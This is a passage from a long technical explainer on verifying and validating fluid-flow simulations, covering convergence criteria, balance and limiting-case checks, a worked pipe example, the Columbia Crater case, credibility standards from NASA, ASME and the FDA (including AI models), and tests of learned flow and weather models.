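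A badly chosen quantity can also settle before the rest of the solution does. Ansys advises against tracking pressure in a simulation of the thin layer next to a surface, because pressure there hardly responds to numerical errors. NAFEMS's *what convergence criteria should be used* recommends watching values at points where the flow is weak. The speed just downstream of an inlet is nearly right from the start, but the heat transfer in a small pocket of slow, separated flow may be the last to settle.

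A stopping rule makes the decision less arbitrary. The High-Lift Prediction Workshop's *ICC and GCC* sets one for simulations of aircraft with flaps and slats extended. The averages of a force over the last 20, 10 and 5 per cent of the iterations must differ by less than 1 per cent, and its standard deviation over the last 20 per cent must also be below 1 per cent. The trend over the last 20 per cent must be essentially flat and get flatter towards the end. The rule leaves out the residuals because it is hard to say how small they should be.

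An invented example shows why the trend matters. After 8,000, 9,000 and 10,000 iterations, the drag of a wing is 301, 299 and 297.4 counts. The last change was only 1.6 counts, or half a per cent. But each change is 0.8 times the one before, and if this continues, the changes still to come add up to

1.6 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 1.6 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 6.4 counts

The drag is therefore approaching 291, so an engineer who stops the run now will get a value 2 per cent too high. The run meets both of the workshop's 1 per cent limits. Only the requirement that the trend be "essentially" flat would rule it out, and the workshop does not define that numerically. The High-Lift Prediction Workshop's *HLPW5 RANS TFG* gives the previous workshop's rule, which limited the variation in lift and pitching moment to 1 per cent and listed no separate test of the trend.

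Some runs settle into a regular oscillation instead of becoming steady. Under the newer rule, these runs are acceptable if the average and the size of the swings both stay constant to within 1 per cent. Lift that swings by 8 per cent could therefore pass if the swings are regular. Such swings may mean that the real flow is unsteady, and if so, the engineer should simulate how it changes with time.

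The High-Lift Prediction Workshop treats its rule as advice on whether to keep iterating, not as a grade for the solution. More iterations are unlikely to improve a run that passes, and a run that fails may still be good.

Poor convergence can account for much of the disagreement between teams. In 2024, drag results for a plain wing and body with the Spalart–Allmaras turbulence model varied by 25 counts across all solutions, but by 5 counts across selected solutions with well-converged residuals. For a variant of the model, selection reduced the range from 64 counts to 6. Discarding results for any reason can narrow the range, so the improvement is convincing only if the organisers chose solutions for their convergence and not for their agreement.

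A simulation can converge and still show a physically wrong flow. Diskin and Park (2026), in *RANS Technical Focus Group (TFG)*, describe wedge-shaped patches of separated flow, nicknamed pizza slices, that appear in RANS simulations behind the brackets holding an aircraft's slats. One numerical technique improved iterative convergence, but the patches remained on the usual grids. Diskin and Park call them spurious, and at steep angles most of the RANS solutions did give less lift than wind-tunnel tests. They also list as an open question whether the Spalart–Allmaras model has more than one solution for the same wing, in which case a run can converge fully to the wrong one.

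### Balances over the whole region

In a few minutes, an engineer can check whether what enters the simulated region balances what leaves it. The NPARC Alliance states the test for any closed surface in the flow, so it also works around one component, such as a single fan in a large building. If the whole region balances but the flow through the fan doesn't, the fault is easier to find.

The acceptable gap depends on what the engineer wants to calculate. A mass gap of 1 per cent hardly matters when choosing a pump, but it makes a calculation of the leak through a seal worthless if the leak is 0.5 per cent of the flow.

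Energy balances are especially useful in cooling problems. Suppose that electronics release 1 kilowatt into a duct carrying 0.1 kilograms of air per second. It takes about 1,005 joules to warm a kilogram of air by 1 kelvin, so the air must warm by

1,000 / (0.1 × 1,005) ≈ 10 kelvin

If the simulated air leaves only 7 kelvin warmer, about 300 watts are missing. Either the energy equation hasn't converged or heat is escaping through a wall that the engineer thought was insulated. Engineers often simulate half of a symmetric duct to save time. A rise of 20 kelvin suggests that the engineer did this and halved the air flow but forgot to halve the heat.

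The balance determines only the average temperature of the air leaving the duct. For the same 10 kelvin rise in air temperature, a chip in the duct could be at 60 degrees or at 160, depending on how well the air cools its surface.

In the water pipe, pressure pushes the water forward and friction at the wall holds it back. Far from the inlet, the flow no longer changes along the pipe, so the two forces on each metre of water must be equal. At a pressure loss of 710 pascals per metre, each force is 1.4 newtons. But if the program computes a loss of only 26 pascals per metre, both forces will be 0.05 newtons and will balance just as well.

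### Bounds, symmetry and limiting cases

Some values are impossible in any flow. Density and absolute temperature can't be negative, and a mixture can't contain more than 100 per cent of anything. Engineers check the highest and lowest values in the whole region, because a bad value in one cell among millions is easy to miss in a picture. Many programs replace an impossible value with the nearest allowed one and print a warning. The final values then pass this check, so the engineer also has to read the warnings.

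Total pressure gives a less obvious bound. In a fluid of constant density, it is the pressure plus ½ρV², where ρ is the density and V the speed. Friction turns some of it into heat, and only a pump, a fan or some other source of work can raise its average from inlet to outlet. Suppose the 50-millimetre pipe narrows to 25 millimetres. The water speeds up from 2 metres per second to 8, and ½ρV² rises from 2,000 pascals to 32,000. The pressure must therefore fall by at least about 30,000 pascals. A computed fall of 28,000 pascals would mean the water had gained energy without any source of work.

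The test applies to the flow as a whole. Fast fluid can drag a slow layer along and raise the total pressure there, so a local rise isn't necessarily an error. A result with far too much friction will still pass, because the test only catches total pressure that is too high.

An engineer can also quickly check whether the flow is symmetric. If a straight, symmetric duct produces a lopsided steady flow, the likely causes are an uneven grid or a run that stopped too early. But real flow can also be lopsided in a symmetric channel. If the channel suddenly widens, for example, flow above a fairly low speed bends toward one wall. An engineer who simulates only half of the channel and assumes the other half mirrors it will miss this.

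A limiting case is a version of the problem with a known answer. With the pump off, the water should be still and the pressure should rise by 9,810 pascals for every metre of depth. With the heating off, the temperature should be the same everywhere. If the engineer doubles the speed in a smooth pipe, the pressure loss should rise by a factor of about 3.4 if the flow is turbulent, but only double if it is not. Passing such tests shows that the program handles the simple case, but that case may leave out the difficult part of the real problem.

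### The pipe against a formula

People have measured the most common flows so often that formulas can predict the results. These formulas usually relate dimensionless numbers, so the same one works for water, oil and air. In *Guidelines for Use of Commercial Software and Diagnostics in Articles*, an editorial in the Journal of Fluids Engineering, Andrews (2011) suggests that authors who don't give their results in dimensionless form don't understand the physics. That is harsh on engineers whose customers want pressures in pascals, but they can easily convert a computed result to dimensionless form and compare it with the formula.

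For the water pipe, the Reynolds number is

Re = ρVD/μ = 1,000 × 2 × 0.05 / 0.001 = 100,000

where D is the width and μ the viscosity. This is far above 2,300, so the flow will almost certainly be turbulent. The German engineer Heinrich Blasius found a formula for the friction factor f of turbulent flow in smooth pipes:

f = 0.316 / Re^0.25 = 0.0178

loss per metre = f × ρV² / (2D) = 0.0178 × 40,000 ≈ 710 pascals

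Blasius's formula becomes less accurate above a Reynolds number of about 100,000, so this pipe is at the edge of the formula's range. A later formula by Ludwig Prandtl gives about 720 pascals. An engineer who computes 690 or 730 pascals has no reason to worry.

Suppose the program gives 26 pascals instead. That matches the loss for smooth flow, where f is 64/Re, or 0.00064, and the loss is 0.00064 × 40,000, or about 26 pascals. The match shows that the run left out turbulence, perhaps because the engineer never switched on the turbulence model. A pump chosen using this result would be about 27 times too weak.

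The wrong run passes almost every other check. Smooth flow whose speed follows a parabola across the pipe is an exact solution of the Navier–Stokes equations at any Reynolds number, so the residuals fall, mass and momentum balance, the flow is symmetric, and refining the grid still gives 26 pascals. Real water doesn't flow this way at 2 metres per second because small disturbances grow into turbulence. The other warning sign is the speed at the centre of the pipe, which is 4 metres per second in the smooth solution and about 2.4 in the turbulent one.

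The loss is exactly 26 pascals per metre only when the flow has stopped changing along the pipe. Smooth flow at this Reynolds number would need about 300 metres to reach that state. An engineer can avoid simulating the full length by simulating a short stretch and feeding the outflow back into the inlet. In a pipe 10 metres long with a uniform speed at the inlet, the average loss would be nearer 120 pascals per metre. This is still much too low, but an engineer looking for 26 might not recognise the cause.

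Other mistakes in the pipe also leave recognisable numbers:

| Computed loss (pascals per metre) | Likely mistake |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | The program reports pressure divided by density |
| 1.7 | The fluid is air, left over from the default settings |
| 26 | The run left out turbulence |
| About 220 | The cells at the wall are too thick |
| 300 | The engineer entered the width as the radius |

For the fourth mistake, the engineer has to look at the grid next to the wall. The friction there is the pressure loss per metre times D/4, or 8.9 pascals. Dividing by the density and taking the square root gives a speed of 0.094 metres per second, which engineers call the friction velocity. The viscosity divided by the density, and then by this speed, gives the thickness scale of the slow layer at the wall:

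0.000001 / 0.094 ≈ 0.00001 metres, or 0.01 millimetres

Distance from the wall in this unit is called y⁺. To compute the wall layer directly, the engineer needs a first cell about 0.01 millimetres thick. The alternative is to use a special rule for the cell at the wall, and the centre of that cell must then normally be at a y⁺ of at least 30, or 0.3 millimetres.

Suppose instead that the first cell is 1 millimetre thick and the program uses no special rule. At the centre of the cell, half a millimetre from the wall, real water moves at about 1.36 metres per second. The program assumes that the speed falls linearly from there to zero at the wall, and calculates a friction of 0.001 × 1.36 / 0.0005, or 2.7 pascals, less than a third of the true value. It then predicts a pressure loss of about 220 pascals per metre. Most programs can plot y⁺ along the wall, so an engineer can easily find the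 mistake by checking that plot.

Ansys warns that single precision may not store enough digits for very thin cells, and it recommends double precision when a program behaves erratically.

Agreement with the formula is good evidence that the computed pressure loss is right for a long, straight, smooth pipe. It doesn't help much with a bend or a valve, and for a rusty pipe it would suggest an error, because the formula assumes smooth walls.

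### Repeating the run with something changed

The remaining checks need more computing time because the engineer has to repeat the run, changing one thing at a time. The engineer usually starts with the grid, since results from three grids give an error band such as the grid convergence index.

It makes sense to settle the grid before trying another turbulence model. Diskin and Park examined results from the 2024 high-lift workshop in which the programs adapted the grids to the flow. They report that the results differed less between two turbulence models than between independent series of grids. An engineer who changed both at once could easily mistake an effect of the grid for an effect of the model. The models can be told apart when numerical errors are small enough. For the plain wing and body, lift coefficients in selected results ranged from 1.075 to 1.080 with the Spalart–Allmaras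 model and from 1.067 to 1.071 with its variant.

If the flow changes with time, the engineer also varies the time step. Ansys recommends using at least 10 to 20 steps for each cycle of the fastest relevant motion, and testing two or preferably three step lengths. Suppose a thermometer 10 millimetres thick sticks across the water pipe. Vortices break away from such a cylinder at a frequency of about 0.2V/d, where V is the water's speed and d is the cylinder's thickness. Here that gives about 40 cycles a second, or 25 milliseconds per cycle, so 20 steps per cycle means a step of 1.25 milliseconds. A 25-millisecond step would span a whole cycle, and the program could miss the vortices completely.

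Smaller steps and cells don't always bring the answer closer to a final value. On very fine grids, a RANS simulation of a turbine blade may begin to show small vortices leaving the blade's rear edge, which the engineer didn't want to compute. Ansys calls this situation difficult because the answer may not settle unless the simulation computes every eddy.

The engineer then repeats the run with the outer boundaries further away. The result of a steady simulation may also depend on its starting guess, though it shouldn't. *Sensitivities of Free-Air RANS and DDES Methods on the High-Lift NASA CRM* (2024), a study from Japan's aerospace agency, examined the effects of the starting guess, turbulence model, grid and convergence for an airliner with its flaps and slats extended. Its RANS results varied widely near stall.

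An engineer who sees a wide spread knows not to rely on any one run. A narrow spread is less informative, because all the runs may share a mistake, like the one behind the 26 pascals.

### Expert judgement

Experienced engineers rely partly on intuition to decide which of these checks matter and whether a strange result is a mistake. That intuition comes from the flows they have seen, and it can mislead them about other kinds of flow. Anyone used to water pipes expects a fluid to slow down when the pipe widens. A gas already moving faster than sound speeds up instead, which is why rocket nozzles flare. An engineer who didn't know this might mistake the increase in speed for an error and change a correct simulation.

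Surprising results are sometimes right. In 1961 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz wanted to repeat part of a simulation of a much simplified atmosphere. He typed in numbers from an earlier printout, which showed three digits although the computer stored six. After about two months of simulated weather, the new run looked nothing like the old one. Lorenz first suspected a faulty vacuum tube.

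Before calling for a repair, Lorenz compared the two printouts to find where the fault had occurred. A broken part would probably have caused a sudden jump. Instead, the runs agreed at first, then differed in the last digit, and the difference roughly doubled every four simulated days. The computer was working properly, and the equations were amplifying the tiny differences caused by rounding. Real weather is sensitive in the same way, so forecasters now run many simulations from slightly different starting conditions to see how far they drift apart.

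Lorenz's surprising result was about how his equations behaved, so he could investigate it with the computer alone, but a surprising claim about a real flow needs more evidence. Andrews argues that readers have no reason to believe a new result until the author has supported it with experiments, test problems, earlier work and careful discussion, and says that all four may be necessary. This standard is sensible because a false effect can still appear in a different program, as Quirk's broken shock did.

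People usually check a result less carefully when it pleases them. In an invented example, 20 of an engineer's 100 runs contain a serious mistake. Ten of those 20 give answers that look wrong, and another 8 runs are correct but look strange. If the engineer investigates only the 18 strange-looking runs, they find mistakes in 10 of them and may well conclude that intuition is a good filter. But they miss the other 10 mistakes, because those runs gave the expected answer.

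One remedy is to make the same checks on every run, whatever the answer. Another is to write down an estimate before the run starts. For the water pipe, this takes about a minute and gives a pressure drop of roughly 710 pascals per metre. Any result outside 650 to 770 would need an explanation. An engineer who has written that down will find it harder to accept 600 just because it allows a cheaper pump.

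## How much evidence a decision needs, from NASA to AI rules

An engineer who has finished these checks still has to decide whether they are enough, which depends on how the result will be used. In 1998 the AIAA tied validity to a stated use but didn't say how much evidence a given use needs. NASA later began to write rules about this, after an accident in which engineers had used a model far outside its tested range.

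### Crater and the loss of Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank 81 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Engineers had about two weeks to work out whether the shuttle could survive re-entry. They used Crater, which was not a CFD program but a single formula for how deeply debris digs into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. In its report of August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board gives it as

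p = 0.0195 (L/d)^0.45 d ρ_P^0.27 (V − V\*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) ρ_T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the damage, and L, d and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is the part of its speed directed straight into the tile, V\* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density.

Engineers had tested the formula by firing small pieces of debris at single tiles. The largest piece had a volume of 3 cubic inches. Nobody tested larger ones, because nobody believed that they could ever hit the shuttle. The foam that hit Columbia measured about 1,200 cubic inches, which is 400 times as much, and the engineers' highest estimate was 640 times. Yet most of the inputs looked normal:

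| Input | Range in which Crater applied | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | Up to 810 | About 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile itself, so hot gas might reach the aluminium underneath. The engineers discounted this prediction because the formula ignored a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile, and because Crater had overestimated the damage in the tests. The first reason had some physical basis. The second was much weaker, because the tests used only small debris and nobody knew whether Crater would also overestimate the damage from a piece this large.

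The fatal damage was to the wing's reinforced-carbon leading edge, not the tiles. The foam broke it, and Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing all seven of its crew. The engineers had a similar formula for the leading edge, calibrated with ice. It predicted a hole if the debris struck at more than 15 degrees, and one of their scenarios had the foam striking there at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, they concluded that it would not break through. Some were uncomfortable with this, but they did no other analysis of the leading edge.

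The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's tools, including Crater, were inadequate for judging damage from debris (finding reproduced by Spaceflight Now). Military cameras might have provided better evidence by photographing the wing in orbit. NASA staff requested such pictures three times, but managers decided against them. Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, had warned by email that without pictures the answers might range "from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible". According to the Board, nobody fully presented the assumptions and uncertainty in the damage analysis to the managers.

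### How NASA grades a model

NASA adopted a standard for models and simulations in 2008, partly in response to the Board's findings. The current revision, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), has 43 requirements and covers every kind of model. A project must meet these requirements only if its directives or contracts include them, but NASA highly recommends them for critical decisions.

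To find out how critical a decision is, the project rates two things on five-point scales. The first is the model's influence, which is "controlling" if there is no other information and "negligible" if there is ample data from the real system. The second is the consequence of a wrong decision, from negligible to catastrophic, which includes death. NASA combines the ratings in a coloured chart:

| Influence of the model | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
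|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| Minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

A model in a red box is a clear candidate for all the requirements. For a model in a yellow box, the project's managers and NASA's technical authority decide together whether to apply them, and for one in a green box there is no pressing need to. Crater's use on Columbia belongs in the right-hand column, and it would have been in a red box unless other evidence, such as clear photographs of the wing, had reduced the model's influence to minor.

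The project also grades the model and its results from 0 to 4 on 11 factors. Five concern how people developed the model, including its verification and validation. The other six concern the particular use, including the quality of the inputs, the uncertainty of the results and how sensitive they are to small changes. Two of the factors bear directly on Crater:

| Level | Validation | Use |
|---|---|---|
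| 4 | All results match the real system across its whole range | Inside the validated range and nearly identical to earlier uses |
| 3 | All important results match the real system in a representative environment | Inside the verified range, with minor differences from earlier uses |
| 2 | Some important results match a representative system | Inside the model's limits, with moderate differences |
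| 1 | The concept is sound and suits the problem | The right type of model, but a first use or a very different one |
| 0 | Not enough evidence | Not enough evidence |

Because the foam was three times as wide as the formula allowed, Crater could have scored no more than 1 for its use. NASA also requires engineers to attach a warning to any result from outside the permitted or tested range, stating which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this may have affected the result. For Crater, an honest engineer would have warned that the debris was 400 times too large and that the effect on accuracy was unknown.

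NASA advises against combining the scores. If a model scores 4 on four of the development factors and 0 on validation, the average is 3.2, which looks good even though nobody has compared the model with reality. NASA requires projects to work out and report the scores, but it sets no minimum scores and leaves each project to define its own acceptance criteria.

### The same question for medical devices

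ASME published V&V 40, a standard for simulations of medical devices, in 2018. According to a NASA handbook (2026), it adapts several concepts from NASA's standard. An engineer who follows V&V 40 first states the question of interest, which is the decision somebody has to make. The engineer then describes the context of use, which covers what the simulation will compute and what other evidence will help answer the question. Next, the engineer rates the model's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision. These two ratings determine the model risk, and a higher risk requires more rigorous evidence.

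Suppose that a company has designed a pump to support a patient's heart, and the question of interest is whether it damages too many blood cells. A simulation predicts damage of 6 on some scale, and the safe limit is 10. (The case and its figures are invented.) The company could use the simulation in two ways:

| | Low influence | High influence |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the simulation | Helps to explain blood tests made at every pump speed | Replaces the blood tests |
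| Consequence of a wrong decision | High | High |
| Model risk | Medium | High |
| Reasonable evidence | Balances, a grid study and a comparison with published measurements | Error bands at every speed, measured inputs, blood tests on a very similar pump and an independent review |

The consequence is the same in both columns, because a harmful pump hurts the patient just as much whether or not anybody simulated it. The columns differ in how much a mistake in the simulation matters. Suppose that in comparisons with earlier pumps, the simulation's predictions were up to 40 per cent too low. The true damage could then be as high as 6/0.6, or 10, which leaves no margin. The company can tolerate that error if it has blood tests at every speed, but not if the simulation is its only evidence. It is reasonable to doubt predictions of blood damage, since most groups in the FDA's nozzle study were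 unwilling to make one.

A simulation's influence on a decision is easy to underestimate. Suppose the company uses the simulation to find the speed at which the pump damages blood most, then tests the pump with blood at only that speed. If the simulation picks the wrong speed, the tests will miss the worst damage. The simulation's influence is therefore closer to high than to low, even though the tests seem to provide most of the evidence.

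The FDA recognises V&V 40 as a standard for medical devices. In November 2023 it published its own guidance on assessing the credibility of simulations that companies submit in support of devices.

### From simulations to AI

In January 2025 the FDA proposed a similar procedure for AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out seven steps:

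1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's output is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the use.

The FDA acknowledges in a footnote that the main ideas in the first three steps come from V&V 40, although ASME wrote that standard for physics-based models. The agency refers companies to its 2023 guidance on device simulations for more on rating consequences.

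In the first of two invented examples of the rating, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and every participant in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants and send them home. The model alone would decide who goes home, so its influence is high. The consequence of a wrong decision is also high, because a participant could have the reaction far from a doctor. The model risk is therefore high, and the FDA may ask for everything on its list and more.

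Drug B comes in vials, and an AI system uses pictures to check whether each vial contains the right volume. The consequence of a wrong volume is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, so the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the risk as medium.

That rating is fair for a fault that affects the whole batch, such as a badly set filling machine, but generous for rare faults. Suppose 10 vials in a batch of 10,000 are underfilled and the manufacturer measures 50. The chance that the sample contains an underfilled vial is about 5 per cent, so in practice the AI system is the only check likely to find one. As with the pump, the rating depends on whether the other evidence could catch the specific mistake the model might make.

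The biggest change from V&V 40 is the attention to data. An engineer can compare a flow simulation with the equations it is supposed to solve, but an AI model's behaviour depends heavily on its training data. The FDA wants those data to be accurate, complete, traceable and relevant, with enough representative patients or manufacturing runs to make them relevant. It also asks companies to describe the model's structure and inputs, and how they chose them, because it may be hard to understand how the model reaches its conclusions.

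The FDA also expects some models to need checking for as long as they are in use. If a hospital replaces the machine that analyses its blood samples, the new readings may differ slightly from those in the training data, and the unchanged model may become less accurate. Engineers face a similar problem when they apply a flow model outside its tested range, but they usually do so deliberately, whereas an AI model's inputs can change without anybody noticing.

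The word "validation" is also confusing in AI. Some developers use it for the stage at which they compare trained models and adjust their settings. The FDA avoids this usage and calls the stage tuning. Tuning, like the calibration of a turbulence model, is not an independent test.

The document has a narrow scope, excluding AI used to discover drugs and AI that only saves office work, such as drafting an application. It is also not binding. In March 2026 the FDA still labelled it a draft and "not for implementation". In June 2026 the FDA web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still listed the January 2025 version, alongside a newer set of principles for good AI practice.

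NASA has extended its standard to AI without writing a new procedure. In its 2026 handbook, NASA says the standard should suit most AI models that predict how a real system will behave, but may suit chatbots and note-taking programs less well. If an AI program prepares a simulation's inputs or automates another part of the work, the assessment has to cover how the program might affect the credibility of the result. NASA suggests checking whether the training data include abnormal conditions, whether the model has learned coincidental patterns, and whether the data are so clean that the model can't cope with noisy measurements. Outsiders often can't make these checks, because a developer may keep the training data private even when it publishes the model's internal numbers. NASA concedes that this can make the model difficult or impossible to evaluate.

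### Do the scores only grade paperwork?

NASA's early standard was especially open to the objection that a team could keep excellent records of a bad simulation. A NASA software handbook notes that one group of the standard's requirements all began with "Shall document" and required nothing beyond the documentation. A team that had done nothing could meet these requirements by clearly documenting that fact. When NASA asked its ten centres in 2008 whether they agreed with adopting the standard, five said no, according to slides by NASA (2010).

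According to the same slides, the scale "does not purport to measure credibility". It grades the results and the rigour of the work behind them, on the premise that more rigorous work generally gives more credible results, other things being equal. ESRD, a software company, describes the charts of these scores as "ordinal assessments of process maturity". Ordinal means that a 4 is better than a 2 but not twice as good. A designer also can't tell from a score whether the drag of a wing is wrong by 5 counts or by 25. That requires an error estimate like the one in V&V 20.

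NASA has since answered part of the objection by changing the rules. The 2024 revision explicitly requires people to verify and validate their models, and the higher validation scores require results that match measurements, so record-keeping alone is not enough. NASA answers the rest by saying that records provide evidence that somebody did the work, and that a team can cite existing records without writing new documents. It also defends checklists by citing research in which surgical teams that used them had fewer deaths and complications. This research supports NASA's case only indirectly, because surgery is very different from simulation, and a checklist that reminds a surgeon to do something differs from a form that an engineer fills in afterwards.

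Columbia is better evidence that records can matter, because the engineers knew things about Crater that the managers never fully heard. A written warning would at least have given the factor of 400 to the people deciding whether to ask for photographs, though it might not have changed their minds. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that, before any analysis had started, shuttle managers had officially said they believed the foam strike was not a safety issue.

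## Learned flow models under the same tests, 2018 to 2026

Under rules like NASA's and the FDA's, engineers need more evidence when the risk is higher, but they still have to choose the tests. This is harder for a learned flow model, which predicts a flow without solving the equations step by step. Its developers collect examples, usually results from an ordinary flow program (a solver), and adjust the numbers inside a neural network until its predictions closely match the examples. An engineer can then give the network a new car shape and get the surface pressure much sooner than from a solver.

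Nothing in this procedure forces a prediction to conserve mass or momentum. The errors also have different causes. Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, suggest a rough formula for them:

error ≈ c₁ h^q + c₂ N^(−β) + ε

Here h is the finest detail the network can represent, N is the number of training examples, and ε is the error left by imperfect training. The other symbols are constants. Refining the grid can shrink only the first term.

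### Which of the older tests still work

Most of the quick checks apply unchanged to learned models. A negative density is impossible whatever program produced it, and a duct with steady flow can't lose 3 per cent of its air. But checking a balance requires data for the whole flow, and many learned models of cars predict only surface pressure.

An engineer can put a learned model's predicted flow into the flow equations and calculate a residual, but this residual is harder to interpret than a solver's. A solver reduces the residual of its own grid equations towards zero, while a learned model usually has no such equations. If a weather model steps six hours at a time, it also provides no values in between for calculating rates of change.

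Limiting cases can also expose errors in learned models. A model that predicts moving water in a level pipe with the pump off is wrong. But if the pump was on in every training example, this failure is only weak evidence about the model's accuracy in normal use.

Of the engineers' tests, blind tests carry over best to learned flow models. Developers set some examples aside before training and test the model on them afterwards. But these examples usually come from the same solver as the training data, so a learned model can match them perfectly and still reproduce the faults in the solver's turbulence model.

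The grid tests mostly don't work on learned flow models. There is usually no sequence of grids on which a model's error must fall at a known rate, so engineers can't measure an order of accuracy or calculate a grid convergence index. They can't use manufactured solutions either, because a fitted network has no equation to which they could add a source term.

Engineers can vary the amount of training data instead. Huang and Stuart trained a network to predict the pressure of fluid seeping through porous rock, and measured its average error on new cases:

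| Training examples | Error (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.918 |
| 2,000 | 0.682 |
| 4,000 | 0.556 |
| 8,000 | 0.491 |

The improvements are 0.236, 0.126 and 0.065 percentage points, each a little over half the one before. If this continues, further doublings will remove only about another 0.07 points, and the error will level off near 0.42 per cent. Four results are too few to prove that it will level off. Huang and Stuart fitted a different curve, on which the error approaches zero but halving it takes about ten times as much data. A larger network reduced the error only from 0.491 to 0.470 per cent. The solver, by contrast, kept getting more accurate as its grid became finer.

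### Comparisons with ordinary solvers

Researchers usually justify learned models by their speed, but many early claims rested on unfair comparisons. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations for fluids and compared its speed with that of a standard method. Of these, 76 claimed to beat the standard method. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 (79 per cent) had used a weak baseline, meaning a standard method that was slower than it needed to be.

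They propose two rules for a fair comparison. The two methods must have either equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard method must be an efficient one for that problem. In an invented example, a solver takes 1,000 seconds to reach an error of 0.1 per cent, but only 2 seconds to reach 5 per cent on a coarser grid. A learned model reaches 5 per cent in 1 second. It is twice as fast as the solver at that accuracy, but a researcher who compared it with the 0.1 per cent run would report a 1,000-fold speed-up.

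McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers. In seven, the solver outperformed the learned model. One learned model that had seemed 1,000 times faster than the original solver was still 7 times faster than the stronger one, but another went from two or three times faster to about 1,000 times slower.

The 79 per cent figure depends on their judgement of which solvers are efficient, although they gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure. They stopped searching in April 2023 and excluded weather models and simulations that use turbulence models, so the figure doesn't describe the learned models most engineers would use today.

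Huang and Stuart's more recent comparisons follow both rules more closely. For a two-dimensional flow, their learned model ran about ten times faster than a good solver at similar accuracy, mainly because it replaced many short time steps with one long one. At high accuracy, the solver performed better in all three of their test problems. The comparisons favour the learned model because they leave out the computation needed for training. Their car model needed 4,000 simulations for training, so a company that wants to test only 200 designs would do better to simulate them directly.

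### Weather models and the reward for blurring

Weather forecasting is the largest trial of learned flow models. Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and similar models learn from about 40 years of past weather, mostly from ERA5, a dataset that combines observations with simulation. They beat the best physics-based models on many standard forecast scores, and forecasting centres have started to use them.

Those scores can reward a physically wrong forecast. Suppose a storm will bring a wind of 10 metres per second to one of two neighbouring cells and leave the other calm, and nobody can tell which. A forecast that puts the storm in one cell has a total squared error of either 0 or 200, so 100 on average. A forecast of 5 metres per second in both cells always has an error of 50. The second forecast has half the average error, although it describes weather that will not happen and has only half the kinetic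 energy of the actual wind.

*PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes nine physical measures to use alongside the scores, including drifts in mass and energy, the energy at each scale, and the balance between wind and pressure.

Learned models do well on that balance, whose absence ruined Richardson's forecast. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) compared three models' winds with the winds that the pressure pattern alone would produce. At most heights, GraphCast and Aurora were slightly closer to perfect balance than ERA5, and ArchesWeather was much closer. Being closer isn't necessarily better, since real winds depart from the balance, especially in storms. But the models also lack fine detail, and smoothing ERA5 to the same level removed most of the difference. The models had learned the right relationship between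 wind and pressure at the scales they could represent.

The missing detail is a separate failure. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) compared the kinetic energy in several learned models with that in the European forecasting centre's physics-based model. FourCastNet already had too little energy at scales of 2,000 kilometres, and most of the others began to fall short between 1,000 and 500 kilometres. Most of these models store values about every 28 kilometres, but their winds were about as smooth as those of a physics-based model with an 80-kilometre grid. In *WP-MIP* (2026), which compares ten-day forecasts, a model from the China Meteorological Administration lost significant energy even at scales of about 8,000 kilometres.

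Newer models produce many possible forecasts instead of one average, which removes much of the reward for blurring. In Selz and Craig's comparison, GenCast, one such model, retained its energy at scales down to about 300 kilometres.

A model can have the right amount of energy at each scale and still transfer energy between scales incorrectly. In the atmosphere, the net transfer is from smaller to larger scales. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, found realistic amounts of energy in GenCast, AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3, but not the expected transfer. NeuralGCM, which computes the large-scale flow with an ordinary solver and learns only the smaller processes, reproduced the transfer but had too little energy at intermediate scales. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports that FourCastNet 3 also gains total kinetic energy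 during a forecast, while most models trained on squared error lose it.

### Disturbing a learned atmosphere

Researchers can also disturb a model's atmosphere in a simple way and check whether it responds as theory predicts. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023) describes two such experiments. One steadily warmed a patch of the tropics by 0.1 degrees a day. The other changed the pressure pattern in one place without changing the wind, after which pressure and wind should adjust towards balance. These tests are demanding because no day in the training data looks like either.

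Very small disturbances have caused the most trouble. In a physics-based model, a tiny error grows extremely fast in storm clouds, then spreads until it affects the weather everywhere. Smaller errors grow faster at first, so each improvement in measurement brings less benefit than the last. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it limits forecasts to about two weeks however good the measurements are.

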